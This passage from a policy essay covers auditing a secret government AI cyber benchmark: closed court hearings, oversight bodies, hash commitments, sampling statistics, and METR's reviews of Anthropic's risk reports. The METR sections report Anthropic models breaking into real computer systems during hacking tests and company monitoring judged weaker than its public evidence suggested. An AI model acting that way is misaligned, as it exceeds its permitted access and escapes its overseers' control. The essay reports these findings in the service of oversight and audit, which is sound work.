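| Judge alone | Nobody | An expert, access to the test beyond the NSA's report, and a way to question the developer |
| Friend of the court | An amicus, who may be a technical expert | A law extending the role to such cases, the right to rerun the test, and leave to question the developer |
| Cleared lawyer | The developer's own lawyer | A cleared expert to help her, the test itself, and leave to question her client about it |
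| British special advocate | A lawyer whom the developer chooses | An expert witness, the right to rerun the test, and a quicker way to get questions approved |
| Canadian special counsel | A lawyer, if the judge appoints one | The same, and a guarantee that the judge will appoint someone |

The expert may be the hardest person to find. British special advocates told the government in 2011 that they could not in practice call their own evidence. Ouseley assumes in one of his recommendations that they can call witnesses in closed hearings, but a suitable witness has to be available. Most people who understand the strongest AI models and have a security clearance probably work for the government or for a developer, possibly a competitor. A court could keep a small panel of cleared academics and pay them itself, so that neither side chose the expert after the dispute began.

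Questions to the developer can also reveal what is in the test. If the expert asked whether the model had been trained on a particular kind of pump controller, the developer would learn that the test involved one. In Britain, the government normally sees a special advocate's request to communicate, so it may also learn which weakness the advocate has found. A judge could reduce both problems by approving in advance a long list of routine questions about versions, training dates, tools and safety filters. The expert could then ask all of them, including the irrelevant ones.

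### Accuracy or false respectability?

JUSTICE, a British legal reform charity, argues that closed procedures are inherently unfair and don't fit a legal system built on open argument between two sides. Closed procedures may also make a weak decision look sound. When a judge upholds a ban after a closed hearing, the public may assume that someone tested the secret evidence thoroughly, although the people best able to find a mistake never saw it.

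Ouseley compared the closed hearing with the usual alternative, in which the judge never saw the evidence, whereas JUSTICE compared it with an open trial. Both comparisons are valid. A special advocate is a poor substitute for a company that can read the charge and bring its engineers to court, but she is a great improvement on a judge reading the government's file alone. A closed hearing therefore makes a decision more accurate only if the government really couldn't have disclosed the evidence.

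One case supports the claim about accuracy. In April 2024, special advocates won a challenge for an Afghan judge and an Afghan journalist whose names were in a leaked British government database. The government had excluded them from a relocation scheme for people the leak had put at risk. Neither knew about the exclusion decisions when the advocates challenged them, so nobody else could have made their case. The court published an open version of its ruling 16 months later, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Divisional Court publishes CLOSED judgment in successful challenge against exclusion from Afghan* (2025).

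It's hard to know how typical such victories are. The ministry's annual reports give dates for the judges' disclosure decisions but not how often a judge made the government reveal something it wanted to withhold. That number would show whether special advocates achieve much in ordinary cases, and publishing it wouldn't expose any source.

Judges can also guard against false respectability by stating whether the open evidence was enough on its own, as Farbey did. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust. The Bingham Centre's *Submission to closed material procedures review*, written with the University of York, proposed regular reviews of closed judgments and a ban on destroying them. Ouseley opposed releasing old judgments, partly because the losing side might try to reopen its case. But if a company lost because of a factual mistake in a closed judgment, reopening the case might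 be the only way to correct it.

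## Audit outside the courts

Closed hearings take place only if someone sues, and a company that knows about a secret restriction may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June. Several official bodies can read secret files without waiting for a lawsuit. They differ in what they can see, who can obstruct them and how much they can tell the public.

| Body | What it may see | Who could weaken it | What it may publish |
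|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Intelligence agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" | Party leaders, who choose the members | A committee can vote to release a secret, but if the president objects, the full chamber decides |
| US inspectors general | Their own agency's records, though the defense secretary can block some Pentagon audits | The president, who can remove them | Reports without classified details |
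| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, though intelligence agencies have often resisted | Congress, which funds it (its head serves a single 15-year term) | Reports without classified details |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | The intelligence agencies' files, unless a minister withholds something | The prime minister, who nominates the members | Reports, after the prime minister has cut sensitive passages |
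| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Any federal department's files except cabinet secrets | The prime minister, who recommends the members | Reports without sensitive details |
| UN sanctions Ombudsperson | Whatever governments agree to share | The Security Council, which sets the mandate | Very little about individual cases |

### What these bodies have found

The Senate committee that had looked into the Data Encryption Standard in 1978 ran a much larger inquiry into the CIA after 2009. The CIA had told presidents and Congress for years that its harsh interrogations had stopped attacks. Committee staff compared those claims with the agency's records. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which concluded that the CIA's accounts of 20 of its most frequently cited successes were wrong in some fundamental respect. The CIA disputed much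 of this, and several Republicans on the committee rejected the report. The CIA's inspector general later confirmed that, during the inquiry, agency employees had improperly searched a computer drive that the Senate staff were using.

Inspectors general are well placed to check many similar files. In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on 29 FBI applications to monitor people inside the United States. The FBI was supposed to keep a file supporting every fact in each application. It couldn't find the files for four applications, and auditors found errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 each. The department later classed only a few of the errors as material. Still, nobody outside had known how common errors were, because the people under surveillance almost never see the applications.

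But a president can remove an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but didn't give them their jobs back.

The GAO showed in 2018 how much an auditor can publish about a secret subject. It reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapons under development, sometimes with simple tools. It didn't name the weapons, so readers could learn how widespread the problem was without an enemy learning where to attack.

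Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee examined Huawei in 2013, long before the government banned the company's equipment from new networks. It found that officials had known since 2003 that BT might buy from Huawei but hadn't told ministers until 2006, a year after BT signed the contract. A court would have had trouble discovering this, because nobody had a reason to sue over advice that ministers had not been given.

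In 2021, Canada's agency published a review of how the country's signals intelligence service discloses the names of Canadians that appear in its reports. The service normally hides these names, but other departments can request them. The service had approved 99 percent of the requests from Canadian departments, but the reviewers judged that 28 percent of all the requests they examined lacked sufficient justification. The agency may also get a role in telecoms regulation under Bill C-8, which would require ministers to tell it within 90 days about any secret order to a phone company.

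None of these five bodies can cancel a decision. The UN Ombudsperson comes closest. The Security Council created the post in 2009 for people who want to be removed from its Al-Qaida sanctions list, which now also covers the Islamic State. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, questions the person seeking removal, and reports to the Council's sanctions committee. If she recommends removal, it takes effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides otherwise or a member refers the case to the full Council.

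Yassin Kadi, the Saudi businessman who fought his listing in European courts, was removed from the UN list through the Ombudsperson in October 2012, nine months before he won his final court case. After reading the government's information, the Ombudsperson can question the listed person again, as long as the questions don't reveal anything confidential. British special advocates can rarely do that. But the Ombudsperson depends on governments to share their evidence, and the job is insecure. One Ombudsperson, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 after complaining that the office lacked institutional independence.

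### Who can audit the AI benchmark

Executive Order 14409 gives none of these bodies a role. The text published in the Federal Register assigns tasks only to executive branch officials. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objected that officials don't have to send Congress even an unclassified summary, that the GAO has no role, and that outsiders can't get the benchmark or the results through freedom of information requests. The last objection is slightly overstated because anyone can still file a request, though a judge would probably let the NSA keep the test classified.

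An executive order also can't repeal existing statutes, so the NSA's inspector general could still audit the benchmark, the intelligence committees could demand a briefing, and Congress could ask the GAO for a report. But none of them has to act. Someone must first suspect a problem, and most of the people who might suspect one can't see the test.

An allied government could also check the results, as Britain's cyber agency did with the December discoveries about encryption. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models. But the framework is unpublished, and outsiders don't know whether it allows developers to share their models with other governments. Conner lists this among the framework's open questions.

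### Research centers as assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal to add an outside check to the scheme. The Defense Department would choose assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, which universities and nonprofits run mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff, and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

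Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the program in which independent assessors inspect cloud services before agencies use them. According to the proposal, another step would take time and money, but the existing contracts keep both manageable.

Under the same proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get covered models early. The criteria would be based on what a partner does. A water utility that didn't get access could see which condition it hadn't met. This part seems easy to adopt, since a list of qualifications needn't reveal anything about the test.

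The research centers would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing center. A center that depends on the NSA for contracts might hesitate to tell the agency that its benchmark is bad. It would be safer to have another body, such as the GAO, choose the assessor and receive a copy of the report.

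Britain has tried something similar with commercial telecom equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Banbury where engineers with British security clearances examined the company's code. Huawei paid for the center, which worried Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, so in 2014 the government added an oversight board led by a senior intelligence official. Auditors checked every year whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

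In 2018 the board reported that it could give only "limited assurance" that Huawei's risks were under control. The cleared engineers had found poor-quality code, and in many cases couldn't confirm that the code they had inspected was the same as the software running in British networks. In 2019 officials added that they did not think the defects were the work of the Chinese state. The engineers' work thus gave the public a specific finding, partly in Huawei's favor. AI assessors would similarly have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer releases.

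### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies also keep secret risk assessments, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has checked some of them. Although these assessments aren't classified, an outsider reading the public version of a company's report is in a similar position to someone reading the public version of an intelligence estimate.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the internal version for METR and assessed one section of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that section, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence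 suggested.

Their best guess was still that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards. A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the right conclusion for a reason that will stop being true as models improve.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut parts of it but did neither, although METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments. According to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic later announced, on October 15, that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis.

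Even without a veto, a company can remove a lot from an audit report. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

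It is useful for anyone who audits secret material to tell readers whether the omissions matter to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier study of four companies, could state that, with a few marked exceptions, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. Readers of the November study know they are taking much more on trust.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public text sounded surer than the private one, as with the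 2002 white paper on Iraq, though far less was at stake. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. On December 4 Anthropic refused to give the committee the full study because the missing information was commercially sensitive. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, wrote to the committee's chair: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

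Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic at all, because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no power that the company can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office building also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

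METR's reviews are good evidence that it is willing to criticize Anthropic, but Gyges is right that its access depends on the company's consent. An assessor whom the NSA could dismiss would likewise depend on the NSA's consent. Congress could fix this by giving the assessor of a classified benchmark a legal right to see it.

### Full reports for officials and redacted ones for the public

California and the European Union require AI companies to publish some of what they know about their models' risks but let them withhold sensitive parts. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and reports on their new models. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then keep the full text for five years and describe, as far as it safely can, the kind of material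 it removed and why. Developers also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027, the office is due to publish anonymized annual reports on safety incidents.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give technical documents to the European Commission on request, and officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also give the Commission's AI Office their safety reports without redactions, and publish a summary where necessary. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A developer can mostly tell whether the strictest duties apply to it, because the law presumes that they do once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

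In both systems the secret belongs to the company, so copying these laws wouldn't help a developer learn what a classified standard requires. But their redaction rules would transfer well. The NSA could write a full record of each decision about a model, deposit it with an auditor outside the NSA, and publish a version that marks and explains every redaction. Keeping the full text matters because an investigator may not know what to ask for until years later.

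### Expiry and declassification dates

An end date for a rule and a release date for its evidence serve different purposes. If an emergency ban lapses after six months, the government has to justify it again to renew it, but the evidence stays secret. Releasing the evidence after five years lets outsiders judge whether the ban was right, though the ban may have ended long before.

US rules already require officials who classify information to choose a date or event that will end its secrecy. If they can't choose an earlier one, the secrecy normally lasts ten years, and can last as many as 25. Historically valuable records become public automatically after 25 years, with exceptions for human sources, weapons designs and several other subjects. Anyone can request an earlier review and appeal the result to an interagency panel, which has released at least part of most documents it has considered.

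Ten years is a very long time in AI, so it would be better to tie the benchmark's declassification to an event than to a date. For example, the NSA could release each set of test questions once it had replaced them, or reveal the old threshold once a freely downloadable model had exceeded it. By then the information would be of little use to anyone trying to cheat but would still help people judge how sensible the threshold had been.

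An expiry date does little if officials renew rules out of habit. Since 1951, US officials have been able to order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. In peacetime, each order expires within a year unless an agency renews it. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many of them old, and officials lifted only a few dozen a year. Whoever decides on a renewal should therefore have to read a new assessment by someone other than the official who wants to keep the rule.

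### Proving that nobody changed the test

If a classified test stays secret for years, a skeptic may suspect that the NSA adjusted it afterwards to justify a decision about one company. A cryptographic hash can settle this suspicion. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a number that people usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The NSA could use it as follows:

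1. It puts the test questions, the scoring software and the threshold into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash and publishes it before testing any models. The file stays classified.
3. Years later it gives the file to an auditor, or to everyone.
4. The auditor computes the hash again. If it matches the published one, the file is the same.

The random number stops people from using the hash to guess the contents. If the file contained only "pass mark: 60 out of 100", an outsider could compute the hash for every mark from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. She can't do that if she also has to guess a random number with 2<sup>256</sup> possible values.

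The NSA would need to publish a new hash whenever it updated the test. The public could then see how often the test had changed and compare the dates of the changes with decisions about particular models. An agency could cheat by publishing hashes of several versions and later revealing whichever version suited it, so it should have to declare which hash is in force at any time.

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the file, but not that the test in it is sound. The questions might have nothing to do with real attacks, or the threshold might be too low. The hash also doesn't show that officials used this test on a given model, or that they ran it properly. The auditor needs the records of each run to check that, and the NSA could publish hashes of those too. Publishing hashes of its notes on the elliptic curve seeds would have let the agency keep the notes secret in 2000 and still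 prove later that they were genuine.

### What an auditor can learn from a few models

Suppose an auditor with full access rechecks 30 randomly chosen NSA decisions that a model is covered, and finds all 30 correct. The NSA could still be getting a fair number of these decisions wrong. If its true error rate were 9.5 percent, each decision would have a 90.5 percent chance of being right, and the chance that all 30 were right would be 0.905<sup>30</sup>, or about 5 percent. Statisticians usually rule out error rates that would make the observed result less likely than that. So at 95 percent confidence, the auditor can say only that the error rate is no higher than about 9.5 percent.

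For *n* decisions without an error, the highest rate she can't rule out is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Decisions rechecked, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be zero. But only a few companies build models near the frontier, so the NSA might take years to make even 30 such decisions. An auditor who has rechecked all of its first eight decisions knows that those eight were right, but she knows much less about the ninth, because a process that fails almost a third of the time could have produced the same record.

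A small sample is much better at revealing a common problem than at ruling out a rare one. The Justice Department's inspector general needed only 25 files to show that errors in surveillance applications were routine. If all 25 had been clean, he couldn't have ruled out errors in one of every nine applications.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but a benchmark can fail in the same way every time. If its simulated networks are much easier to break into than real ones, the NSA will overestimate every model's hacking ability, and an auditor who reruns the same test will get the same wrong answers. The auditor also has to sample models that the NSA cleared, not only those it designated, to find dangerous ones it cleared by mistake.

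Someone also has to check that the list of cases is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which its models had got into real computer systems, and reported three. In August, employees gathering files for METR noticed that the search had missed a set of records. Those records contained a fourth case, which an auditor who rechecked only the original three would not have found. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

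Because there are so few decisions, the auditor has to examine how each one was made. Eight models taking a test with 100 tasks produce 800 scores. If she checks 59 at random and finds them all correct, she can be fairly confident that less than 5 percent of the scores are wrong. She can have the NSA test a model whose abilities are already well known, without telling the testers which model it is. And she can ask experts who have broken into real networks whether the tasks resemble that work.

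METR (2026) did this kind of work in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. But Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff that was too small and poorly worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6 would have approved the report, and the company could have used the same survey to clear a much more capable model.
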